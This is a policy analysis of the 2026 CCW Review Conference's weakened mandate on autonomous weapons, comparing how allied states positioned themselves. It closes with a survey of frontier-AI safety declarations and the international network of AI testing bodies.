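Support also shrinks as the request becomes more specific. In October 2026, 163 states voted for the General Assembly resolution that urged the CCW to negotiate. Campaigners count 130 that have signalled support for a new treaty. By September, 76 had accepted the expert group's draft as a basis for negotiations. About a dozen backed a one-year deadline at the November conference, and seven had put their names to a proposal for one. These counts are not a strict ranking of support, since a state could want a treaty and think one year too short.

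Some of this support is more than talk. Most governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions in the CCW joined the treaty that Norway organised outside it. Members of parliament can also quote a minister's earlier statements to the government when another forum opens. Allies have sometimes opposed a treaty openly when they could have left that to others. After the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, The Japan Times (2021) listed Japan and the United States among the countries that had blocked progress towards binding rules.

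### What states asked the conference to do

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what the expert group should do next. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a new protocol. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the seven states wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting. Their proposal listed no specific prohibitions and would have started from the text that the expert group adopted in September. They thought the parties should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating, since further discussion would only repeat old arguments.

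Belgium was the only one of the seven under the American nuclear umbrella. Signing exposed it more than voting for a resolution would have, because the proposal had few signatories and the United States opposed its aim. But Belgium could be fairly sure that the conference would not adopt the proposal. Belgium's national ban on cluster munitions, passed before any treaty required one, is better evidence than its signature that it would accept limits on its own forces.

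On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, joined a statement on the conference's task. Britain did not. France and Britain had already differed in September, when France told the other parties that the next mandate could be to negotiate, while Britain asked only for a mandate that built on the September text and could "command broad support", according to the United Nations transcript. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so nuclear status cannot explain the difference.

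The next day Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who would chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, released a draft mandate. Løvold reported that it called for a draft protocol by 2028 and fifteen days of negotiations in each of the two years. Schialer and the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, then consulted delegations privately.

The United States set out its own plan in a paper of 4 November. According to 日本時事新聞, the United States argued that a non-binding text would be easier to revise as technology changed and that states could carry it out without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown that autonomous weapons needed new legal limits, and that autonomy used well could reduce the danger to civilians. Under the plan, the parties would have until the end of 2029 to write a first version and would report to the next Review Conference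 in 2031.

The speed argument is partly convincing, because a CCW protocol needs ratifications before it takes effect, while a defence ministry can adopt guidelines in months, as Australia did with the REAIM texts. But a government that wanted quick results should not need three years to produce the first version of a voluntary text.

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Formal meetings |
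|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | New protocol | Draft by 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Decision of 21 November | Instrument, legal form undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

### A conference without an agenda

Russia used the consensus rule in a dispute over procedure, before any discussion of weapons. For several years it had objected to how observers, including campaign groups and the European Union, take part in CCW meetings. In 2024 it would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, so the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society*, 2024).

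These disputes made it hard to find anyone to preside over the Review Conference. The Eastern European group gave up its right to nominate a president, Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported. The task then passed to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, which had no candidate either. Western states put Thöni forward in June 2026, five months before the conference opened.

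At the preparatory session that September, Russia accepted the rules of procedure for that session only, on condition that observers kept to their specialities and accused no state, according to the United Nations transcript. On 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols ended without adopting their agendas. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and wanted an assurance that the whole observer segment would stop if any party complained that a speaker had become political.

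Russia aimed its conditions on observers mainly at the EU, which often uses its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland, speaking as holder of the EU presidency, called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Britain and Panama also objected, as did the United States, which shared Russia's dislike of new legal rules but opposed it on procedure.

American allies had already taken the same side in November 2025, when Australia's *Working paper* (2025) objected, on behalf of 50 states including Australia, to attempts to shut observers out. All nine countries compared here except Türkiye signed it. Their agreement is weak evidence of their views on weapons, since signing meant criticising Russia without opposing the United States.

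Russia blocked the agenda when the Review Conference opened on 16 November. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure that week, and they dropped the preamble of their final declaration because they could not agree on it. They still discussed the mandate, largely in closed meetings. Blocking the agenda gave Russia a bargaining advantage, because delegations that wanted some result had less time to get it and more reason to avoid another dispute.

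### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The fullest public account of the final days comes from Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty. He reports that a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark text that at least one party does not accept. Some wanted "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol".

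Delegations also disagreed about what the new rules would do. They settled on a sentence under which the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". A state that thinks existing law is sufficient could accept that sentence and then argue for two years that no new rule was necessary.

On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen. Few delegates seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states add protocols. Supporters of a treaty then settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and soon afterwards they gave up the presumption too.

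At about two on Saturday morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer committed anyone to a treaty. Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to lack instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, the drafters had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

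Changing "negotiate" to "elaborate" allows a delegation to discuss a text at length without accepting that the aim is to settle the terms of an agreement. Removing "prohibitions and restrictions" also left open whether the instrument would forbid anything.

Løvold attributes the last objections to Russia alone, although he holds the United States equally responsible for the outcome. It is therefore unclear whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock wording. While Russia was refusing, neither the United States nor any ally that disliked the text needed to state its position. The conference's final document does not name the states that objected.

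Under the decision, the expert group will draft an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states can carry it out. The group will also consider whether the law needs developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. It must make that recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it again in 2028.

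Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward", Jurist reported. That description is fair, because until 2026 the group's task was to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it must write the instrument. The conference also endorsed the elements adopted in September. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to an Associated Press report.

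The Red Cross was less satisfied. It argued in a paper for the conference that the September text largely confirmed general principles, and that states still had to agree to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support, but negotiators dropped it in September.

Any of the seven states that had proposed a protocol could also have blocked the weak mandate, but none did. Stop Killer Robots had urged governments to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, and Panama had questioned in September whether another round of discussion would be worth the cost. A failed conference produces no new rules, which is acceptable to Russia but a loss for Belgium. The veto is therefore much more useful to a state content with the present law. By accepting the compromise, treaty supporters also put off deciding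 whether to start talks somewhere else.

### Where the allies stood on Schialer's draft

Norway's position is the clearest after Belgium's. In October it asked for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions and regulations, close to what Schialer proposed. It was not one of the seven states behind the one-year plan, so it may have preferred Schialer's longer timetable, or only thought that a draft from a committee chair had a better chance.

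At the preparatory session, Japan's delegate wanted the parties to continue "substantive discussions" in the CCW and work towards rules that could command consensus, but did not ask for negotiations. The delegate stressed that the 128 parties included "major players". In 2024 Japan told the UN that it wanted effective rules, not legally binding provisions. 日本時事新聞 found no record in the November conference's published documents of what Japan said there. The earlier statements suggest that the adopted mandate suited Japan better than Schialer's draft did, but Japan's view may have changed since 2024.

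South Korea took a similar position in September, when it asked for a mutually acceptable arrangement for "future discussions". Both governments asked for a process that every party could accept. Russia would not accept negotiations, so this amounted to asking for something weaker than a negotiating mandate, though neither government rejected a protocol outright.

The best evidence for Australia, Canada and the Netherlands is indirect, because delegations discussed the draft in private. All three voted in 2025 for the General Assembly's paragraph on future negotiations. Australia's other statements suggest that it would have preferred a non-binding text. In early September, Canada was willing to accept a stronger expert text than the one the group adopted, though the stronger text would not have bound it. The Dutch diplomat In den Bosch promised the committee's chair, Schialer, his full support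 both as outgoing chair of the expert group and "in my national capacity". He made that promise six weeks before Schialer released the draft, so the Dutch were promising to cooperate with Schialer as chair.

These three governments might have backed Schialer's draft in the closed meetings, opposed it or said nothing. The result would have been the same in each case, so we cannot infer their preferences from the adopted mandate.

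### The case for leaving the CCW

Critics of the CCW think that another mandate will meet the same vetoes. The parties adopted their last protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. Yvette Issar, of the Quaker United Nations Office in Geneva, argues that consensus there has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". A state can then demand concessions on unrelated matters before it agrees to a proposal, as Russia did with the EU's speaking rights. Many other international bodies can settle procedural disputes by vote.

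A week before the decision, the Norwegian Red Cross's secretary-general, Grete Herlofson, said it would greatly surprise her if Washington and Moscow accepted legal limits in the CCW. She urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process like those that produced the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. After the conference, Løvold likewise wrote that states serious about the problem would have to act outside the CCW.

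Moving talks out of forums that require consensus would make governments' positions clearer. If talks were decided by majority vote or open only to supporters of a treaty, Canada or the Netherlands could no longer rely on Russia to block an agreement. Each would have to decide whether to attend and whether to sign. Some governments that now call for a treaty would probably raise objections, as Japan, Poland and Romania did when Norway asked for a commitment on cluster munitions in 2007.

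Formal treaty talks can begin inside the convention without unanimity. In September Panama suggested exploring Article 8, which lets a majority of the parties have a conference called to consider a new protocol. Most parties were ready to negotiate by then. But the article requires such a conference to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus. A majority could therefore start negotiations but could not adopt a protocol if another state objected.

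### The case for staying

The main argument for the CCW is that a treaty does the most good if the countries with the most advanced weapons join it. Singapore, which has no defence treaty with the United States, said in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. Its delegate called such an instrument the "gold standard" that many want, provided states did not conclude it too early.

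For Japan, the argument is also about its neighbours. China abstained on the October 2026 resolution, and Russia and North Korea voted against it. 日本時事新聞 argues in an editorial passage that a protocol without these countries would bind Japan but leave their weapons unregulated. This holds for China and Russia but is weaker for North Korea, which is outside the CCW anyway.

Some supporters of a treaty also want to keep the talks in the CCW, which suggests that not every defence of the convention is an excuse for avoiding one. South Africa asked in September for "a clear negotiating mandate" and, in the same speech, warned against moving the talks outside the convention. Brazil, one of the seven, thought the CCW offered the best route to meaningful rules but said that the aim could not be "indefinitely postponed". The European Union had called it the relevant forum in 2025, and expected "concrete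 results by the end of 2026". It will be easier to judge how patient EU members are once the EU decides whether a mandate to elaborate an instrument counts as such a result.

In 1995 the convention's parties agreed by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. But few armed forces had invested much in those weapons at the time. Several armies now have large programmes that a rule on autonomy would affect, which makes the 1995 ban a less encouraging precedent.

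Russia's support is also awkward for those who defend the CCW. In September its delegate called the CCW "the best possible platform" and said that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. A state that opposes new rules has good reason to favour the one forum where it can block them. Other states can defend the CCW sincerely, but those that want a treaty have to weigh what they gain from Russia's presence there, which may be a shared definition, agreed in September, and whatever restraint a non-binding text would bring.

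Much therefore depends on whether the United States would ever accept a binding rule. If it might, an ally loses a good deal by leaving, since a treaty without Washington creates the legal problems for joint operations that allied defence ministries fear. If it won't, an ally that stays is choosing a non-binding text with the Americans over a treaty without them, and should say so. In its November paper, the United States called a non-binding text the best option and saw no proven need for new legal limits, so for now it looks more likely to reject a binding rule.

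By early December 2026, no allied middle power was publicly known to have promised to join talks outside the CCW. The Norwegian government had not publicly taken up the Norwegian Red Cross's call to prepare an alternative. The expert group meets again on 1 March 2027. A treaty supporter that expects the same result from that session will have to either wait for the 2028 report or invite other governments to its own conference.

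## Similar countries that chose differently

Governments seldom explain their motives, and the consensus rule lets them keep quiet about their positions too. Comparing countries that are alike in one important respect is a rough way to infer their reasons. If two countries rely equally on the United States but take different positions, dependence cannot explain the difference. The consensus rule can hide a difference between two governments but can hardly cause one, because it applies to every CCW member alike.

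### Belgium and the Netherlands

Belgium and the Netherlands both belong to NATO and the European Union, and neither borders a hostile state. Both reportedly host American nuclear bombs. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which reviews how states treat the nuclear ban treaty, urges Belgium to give them up. Dependence and threat therefore predict the same position for the two countries. A reputation for making rules predicts that both governments will be active, but not whether they will chair talks or campaign for a treaty. The arms industry predicts little, since both countries have companies that new rules could affect.

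Belgium and the Netherlands both abstained on AI in nuclear command, as dependence predicts, but they differed on autonomous weapons. Belgium sponsored the UN resolutions of 2024 and 2025 and was one of the seven states that proposed a protocol in October 2026. The Netherlands did none of these things.

Their parliaments had also taken different views. In its *Résolution visant à interdire l'utilisation, par la Défense belge, de robots tueurs* (2018), the Belgian Chamber of Representatives asked the government to work with like-minded countries for a worldwide ban on killer robots and to ensure that Belgian forces never used them. It recalled Belgium's leading role in the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Belgium had passed the world's first national landmine ban in 1995, according to *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation*, a page from its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign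 Affairs. In December 2022, the Dutch parliament rejected a motion to work for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, as the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Autonome wapens* (2022) records. But the parties in favour held almost half the seats, and some opponents may have thought the motion unnecessary because the government had already joined the European two-tier proposal.

The timing makes it doubtful that Belgian diplomats are simply carrying out the 2018 resolution. In *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006*, two Green members of parliament, Aerts and Maouane (2024), complained that Belgium had argued in Geneva for a non-binding political declaration despite the resolution, which the Chamber had passed almost unanimously. As late as December 2025, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the Belgian diplomat Schelstraete (2025) presented a binding instrument, a political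 declaration and a code of conduct as open possibilities. His list of Belgian priorities included the two-tier approach, legal reviews and meaningful human control, but not binding rules. Ten months later Belgium signed the proposal for a protocol.

Belgium's parliament became less willing to act at home as the government became more ambitious abroad. In April 2024 the Chamber's defence committee approved, on first reading, a bill by the Flemish socialist Kris Verduyckt to add killer robots to the weapons that Belgian law prohibits. He said it covered only offensive weapons that target people. Peter Buysrogge, a Flemish nationalist and main author of the 2018 resolution, opposed the bill. He thought offensive and defensive weapons were often very hard to tell apart, and he wanted Belgium to invest in automatic air defence. The committee's report, *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8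 juin 2006* (Ponthier, 2024), records that he still wanted Belgium to lead internationally, which Verduyckt called contradictory. Parliament ran out of time before the June election, as The Brussels Times had expected in *Belgium delays decision on arming future drones*.

The Greens then introduced a similar bill, and on 26 March 2025 the committee rejected it by 12 votes to 4. Ponthier (2025), in a report with the same title, records the debate. Theo Francken, a Flemish nationalist who became defence minister in February 2025, had argued that Ukraine needed such weapons to win the war. He called a total ban on research and development unrealistic and said that the Belgian gunmaker FN Herstal was fully engaged in the field. He cited the company as a sign of where the technology was going, not as a reason to protect its sales. Christian democrats and Flemish socialists said that Belgium must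 be able to fight on equal terms and should seek an international ban instead. The head of the armed forces, however, had written to the committee in support of a ban.

Coalition politics probably explains this combination. Verstraete's *Will the New Government Safely Navigate Belgium Through Turbulent International Waters?* (2025) describes the government that took office in February 2025 as an alliance of ideologically different parties. The Flemish nationalists got the defence ministry, and the centrist Les Engagés got the foreign ministry. A treaty that also binds other countries may be the only restriction on these weapons that all the governing parties can accept. The same parties have moved towards arming the military's drones, and when the defence committee backed the plan, the Flemish socialists added an amendment requiring human control (Belga News Agency, *Belgian parliament committee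 approves plan to arm military drones*).

Belgium banned landmines and cluster munitions before any treaty required it to, but so far it has declined to do the same with autonomous weapons. Its signature on the seven-state proposal is therefore weaker evidence than its history suggests that it would accept limits on its own forces. Still, a government can sincerely want a rule for everyone and refuse to follow it alone, and much of arms control is based on that reasoning.

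The Dutch chairmanship may explain part of the remaining difference. Schelstraete notes that Belgium chaired the expert group in 2021 and began co-sponsoring the UN resolution two years later. A country may therefore speak more freely once it no longer has to be neutral. If the Netherlands now joins Belgium in calling for a protocol, the two will have differed mainly in timing. The Dutch speech to the First Committee in 2025, *UNGA 1C80*, gives some reason to doubt this. The delegation recognised the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities" and asked for new measures where existing law "does not suffice".

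### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand and Australia signed the same defence treaty with the United States in 1951. The United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986 over the country's ban on nuclear ships, calling it "a friend, but not an ally", according to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. Prime Minister David Lange said that losing the alliance was a "price we are prepared to pay". Parliament wrote the policy into law in 1987. NZHistory's *New Zealand becomes nuclear free* reports that 52% of New Zealanders in a 1989 poll preferred breaking defence ties to admitting nuclear-armed ships.

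The explanations based on dependence, the arms industry and reputation all predict that New Zealand will support a treaty on autonomous weapons more readily than Australia. New Zealand has nothing like Australia's Ghost Shark programme, and the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *New Zealand Disarmament and Arms Control Strategy 2024-2026* describes the country's record on disarmament as well respected abroad and useful to the national interest. The threat explanation is harder to apply because neither country has a hostile army nearby, although Australia worries more about China.

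In RNZ's *NZ could take a global lead* (August 2021), three scholars at the University of Canterbury predicted that concern for American and Australian partners and the hope of profitable research would keep New Zealand from leading the push for a ban. If it promoted one, its forces might lose their place in joint exercises where allies tried out the technology. At the time, New Zealand had not joined the 30 states calling for a ban.

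Three months later, a New Zealand Cabinet committee chaired by Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern agreed instead to seek a binding instrument, with an express ban on weapons that nobody could predict or control well enough. Ministers did so although they noted that some autonomous weapons offered military benefits and that New Zealand's close military partners were pursuing them. They also agreed to support voluntary guidelines in the meantime, and were open to working in "any other credible fora that emerge" besides the CCW. They gave military reasons as well as ethical ones, arguing that states needed rules partly to realise the benefits of autonomy.

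A centre-right government took over in New Zealand in late 2023 and kept the policy. Ministers reaffirmed it in 2024, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, so party politics is an unlikely explanation for it. New Zealand also endorsed the American Political Declaration in 2024, as an interim measure on the way to binding rules. Its delegation to the CCW said that voluntary initiatives were no substitute for new limits. The country was a main sponsor of the 2025 resolution, according to the ministry's *2025 UNGA First Committee Cluster statement*, and one of the seven states behind the proposal for a protocol. Australia still opposed a binding treaty as of May 2026.

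The result fits the dependence explanation, but New Zealand had already been without the American guarantee for 35 years when it adopted the policy. Losing the guarantee may have made the policy possible, but did not cause it. If voters in the 1980s disliked certain weapons enough to give up the alliance, the same attitudes could explain the later policy without the alliance mattering much. On AI in nuclear command, where the guarantee should matter most, Australia and New Zealand both voted yes.

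New Zealand's government has considered joining the technology part of AUKUS, which would tie its forces more closely to Australian and American systems. If New Zealand joined and then softened its position on a treaty, that would be much better evidence that dependence explains these positions than the current difference between New Zealand and Australia.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea both host large American forces and rely on the American nuclear umbrella, so based on dependence alone, we would expect them to take similar positions. Other factors suggest that Japan will accept limits more readily. Unlike South Korea, it has no land border with North Korea, and it exported almost no weapons until 2014, when it loosened a ban dating from the 1960s and 1970s. Japanese governments have also made disarmament part of their country's reputation since the bombing of Hiroshima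 and Nagasaki.

On older weapons those predictions hold. Japan joined the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, and South Korea joined neither.

Japan at first went further than South Korea on autonomous weapons, but only in what it promised about its own forces. It told the expert group that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, but would keep using autonomy under human control, which it said could reduce errors and save labour. In 2025 its defence ministry included the pledge in guidelines on AI in new equipment. South Korea has made no comparable promise.

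Japan's position on a treaty has stayed close to South Korea's. In late 2018 South Korea joined the United States, Russia and Israel in refusing to support negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots*. Three years later Japan helped to block progress towards binding rules, The Japan Times reported, and in September 2026 neither country asked for a mandate to negotiate. After the November conference, News On Japan's *International Treaty to Regulate AI Weapons Fails to Reach Agreement* described several countries as cautious but named only the United States and Russia, so Japan may have left the objections to others this time.

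Japan opposed binding rules in 2021, when it had hardly any arms exports to protect, which is strong evidence that protecting exports was not its main motive. That motive could become stronger, though. In 2024 the government decided to allow the fighter it is developing with Britain and Italy to be sold to other countries, and in 2025 Australia chose a Japanese design for its new frigates.

Japan has pledged not to build weapons that operate with no human involvement, but a treaty could restrict it more than the pledge does. A two-tier treaty would also regulate systems that Japan does want. The pledge applies only to Japanese forces, while a treaty could restrict the help Japan gives to American forces that use restricted weapons, including forces based in Japan. Japan's dependence on the United States explains its combination of a national pledge and resistance to a treaty better than threat,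 industry or reputation does. Its actions are also all consistent with its stated wish to include the major military powers.

Japan and South Korea voted slightly differently on AI in nuclear command, with South Korea the more reluctant. Japan's disarmament reputation and the nearer threat to South Korea could explain the difference equally well.

### Canada and Norway

Canada led the campaign for the landmine treaty, and Norway led the one for the cluster munitions treaty. Both belong to NATO, and neither hosts nuclear weapons. If dependence on allies explains their positions on autonomous weapons, those positions should be similar. If concern for reputation explains them, both countries should lead efforts to restrict these weapons. If the level of threat explains them, Norway should be more cautious than Canada because it borders Russia.

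Norway has been bolder than Canada. It wrote its 2022 proposal with other European countries, while Canada wrote one with the United States. Løvold reported that in October 2026 Norway called for "a strong negotiation mandate".

Canada had once sounded at least as ambitious. In December 2019, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau told his foreign minister by letter to work for a ban. In March 2022, Canada signed a paper that restated existing law. Its geography, its alliance and its history of making treaties had not changed in between, so they cannot explain the difference. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but diplomats from six countries had probably agreed on most of the paper before then.

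In 2019 the Trump administration had little interest in writing rules with allies, but by late 2021 the Biden administration was proposing a code of conduct. Canada could then influence an American text, and perhaps gave up some of its own aims to do so. When the United States turned against the UN resolutions in 2025, Canada still voted for every paragraph on autonomous weapons. This suggests that Canada compromises when the United States is drafting rules but does not follow it in rejecting them.

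Canadian policy may have barely changed. After Trudeau's letter, campaigners did not add Canada to their list of about thirty states calling for a ban, which suggests that Canadian diplomats had not taken up the demand in Geneva. Canada currently supports the talks and their two-tier approach, but it has not joined the states leading the push for a protocol.

Close military ties with the United States might explain why Canada and Norway chose differently better than overall dependence on it does. Since the late 1950s Canada has shared an air defence command with the United States, now called NORAD, which is led by an American general with a Canadian deputy. A treaty on autonomous weapons could put the two countries in that command under different rules. But Germany hosts far more American troops than Norway does, and it joined the same European proposal as Norway in 2022. The European allies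 may have joined because they could write a proposal together, whereas Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea had no similar group of neighbours under the American security guarantee.

Individual leaders may matter too. Jonas Gahr Støre, the foreign minister who launched the talks on cluster munitions in 2006, became Norway's prime minister in 2021. He knows from experience that a treaty can succeed without the United States, but his government has not promised to start one on military AI. It has also been more careful than Canada on nuclear matters, abstaining when Canada voted to add the issue of AI in nuclear command to the 2026 agenda. Russia bases nuclear submarines close to the Norwegian border, which gives Norway a strong reason to protect the American deterrent.

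### Comparing many countries at once

Pairs of countries cannot show how often a pattern holds. *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots*, by the Czech political scientist Ondřej Rosendorf in Contemporary Security Policy, takes a wider view. It treats support for a ban as a response to expected military innovation that has not yet arrived. In a passage recorded by Altmetric, which tracks mentions of research, Rosendorf concludes that states' preferences are asymmetric. He thought it would be "exceedingly difficult" to bring in the most relevant countries, including South Korea, if campaigners insisted on a prohibition. The mandate adopted in November 2026, which left out prohibitions at Russia's insistence, supports his view so far.

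Studies that compare states that could build autonomous weapons with many that could not are good for explaining why the United States and Costa Rica disagree. They are less useful for explaining differences between Belgium and the Netherlands, which have nearly the same wealth, alliances and technology.

Nine countries are too few for statistics, and a rule can easily fit them by chance. In 2025 six of the nine voted for the paragraph on future negotiations, while Japan, South Korea and Türkiye abstained. South Korea and Türkiye are the two largest arms exporters of the nine, so the rule that large exporters resist negotiations fits all of them except Japan. But France and Britain, which export more than either, voted for the paragraph. Someone who had seen the votes could define "large exporter" in a way that made the industry explanation look strong.

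### How the explanations did

In this table, "fits" means an explanation predicted the main difference, or the similarity, between the two positions. "Unclear" means it predicted nothing definite or the evidence is too limited to tell.

| Explanation | Belgium and Netherlands | New Zealand and Australia | Japan and South Korea | Norway and Canada | Canada, 2019 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
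| Dependence on the United States | Fails | Fits | Fits | Fails | Fails |
| Hostile neighbour | Fails | Unclear | Fits on mines, fails on AI | Fails, except on nuclear AI | Unclear |
| Arms industry | Unclear | Fits | Fails | Unclear | Unclear |
| Reputation for making rules | Unclear | Fits | Fails | Fits Norway only | Fails |
| Consensus rule | Chair's neutrality may matter | Same for both | Same for both | Same for both | Unchanged |
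| Party politics at home | Fits in part | Fails | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Dependence on the United States is consistent with the different choices in both Pacific pairs, but not in the NATO pairs. This may be because each Pacific ally deals with Washington largely on its own, while a NATO member can disagree alongside other members. With so few cases, the pattern could also be chance.

New Zealand and Australia are less informative than they look because they fit three explanations at once. A country that leaves an alliance also tends to buy fewer of its partner's weapons and to seek influence through diplomacy instead, so the effects of the three are hard to separate. Belgium and the Netherlands are so alike that small things can explain their difference, such as which party holds a ministry or who happens to be chair. The cases are also not fully independent, because the countries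 influence one another. Belgium's position may owe something to Austria's, and Japan's to South Korea's.

Motives remain the hardest part to observe. Unusually, New Zealand's government published a Cabinet minute that shows ministers weighing their partners' plans before deciding. The Belgian committee reports are the next most revealing source, although the governing parties declined several times to explain their votes. For Canada and Japan, the public record is mostly speeches, joint papers and votes, which can rule out some explanations but cannot show what ministers said to one another before they chose.

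## What this implies for coalitions on AI safety

The same governments are also trying to agree on rules for the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. The main fears are that someone will use a model to build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or that its developers will lose control of it. As with military AI, nearly all the international texts so far are declarations, but support for them among the allies follows a different pattern.

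### What the allies have signed

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Six of the nine countries in this report were among them: Australia, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Türkiye. South Korea co-hosted the next summit in May 2024. The same six signed its ministerial statement, which accepted that frontier AI could pose "severe risks", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

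The United States then changed course, as it did on military AI. In February 2025 it refused to sign the statement from a summit in Paris. Britain also refused, citing national security and "global governance", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. China and eight of the nine countries signed. Türkiye is the only one of the nine missing from the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

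A year later in New Delhi, the United States endorsed a declaration along with China and 84 other countries. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea were among them, ThePrint reported. The text contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), and that may be why all these countries could sign it.

Norway and Finland published a more demanding text on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and to give outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when models pass certain capability levels. Leaders or foreign ministers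 of 20 countries signed it, as did the president of the European Commission.

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next meeting on 9 November, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) said that others could still sign. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, because Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, but only nine companies. Sakana AI, a Tokyo firm, was no longer listed, and neither the Canadian nor the Dutch government explained why.

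The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The table shows where the nine countries stand, with Britain, France and the United States for comparison. The last column refers to the network of government testing bodies described below.

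| Country | Seoul statement, May 2024 | Paris statement, February 2025 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 | Testing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Signed | Signed | Signed | No | Member |
| Belgium | No | Signed | No | No | Through the EU |
| Canada | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Member |
| Japan | Signed | Signed | No | Signed | Member |
| Netherlands | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Through the EU |
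| Norway | No | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |
| Poland | No | Signed | No | No | Through the EU |
| South Korea | Signed | Signed | No | No | Member |
| Türkiye | Signed | No | Signed | No | No |
| *Britain* | Signed | No | No | Signed | Member |
| *France* | Signed | Signed | No | Signed | Member |
| *United States* | Signed | No | No | No | Member |

A government's position on military AI is a poor guide to its position on frontier models. Belgium, which pushed hardest of the nine for a treaty on autonomous weapons, signed neither of the autumn 2026 texts. Türkiye, the most reluctant of them on weapons, signed the one that proposes an international institution. Some absences may mean little, since a leader who was not invited to Paris could hardly have signed on the day, and the European Commission had already signed the September text. But Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain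 also signed the September text themselves.

### The network of testing bodies

Allied governments have also formed a network, which is more durable than a declaration. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together the public bodies that test advanced models. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

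Members have written guidance on how outside evaluators should define what they are testing, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, so that a weak test does not make a dangerous model look safe. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that members completed the guidance around a meeting in Seoul that summer. Canada's institute added a paper on what evaluators should publish, which favours openness except for details that could help someone cause harm, such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons.

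The United States stayed in the network but refused to sign the Paris texts. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" there, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). Any ally would also promote its own interests. The network suits Washington because its members compare methods and do not set limits, and removing "safety" from the network's name probably made it easier to stay.

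### Which of the forces carry over

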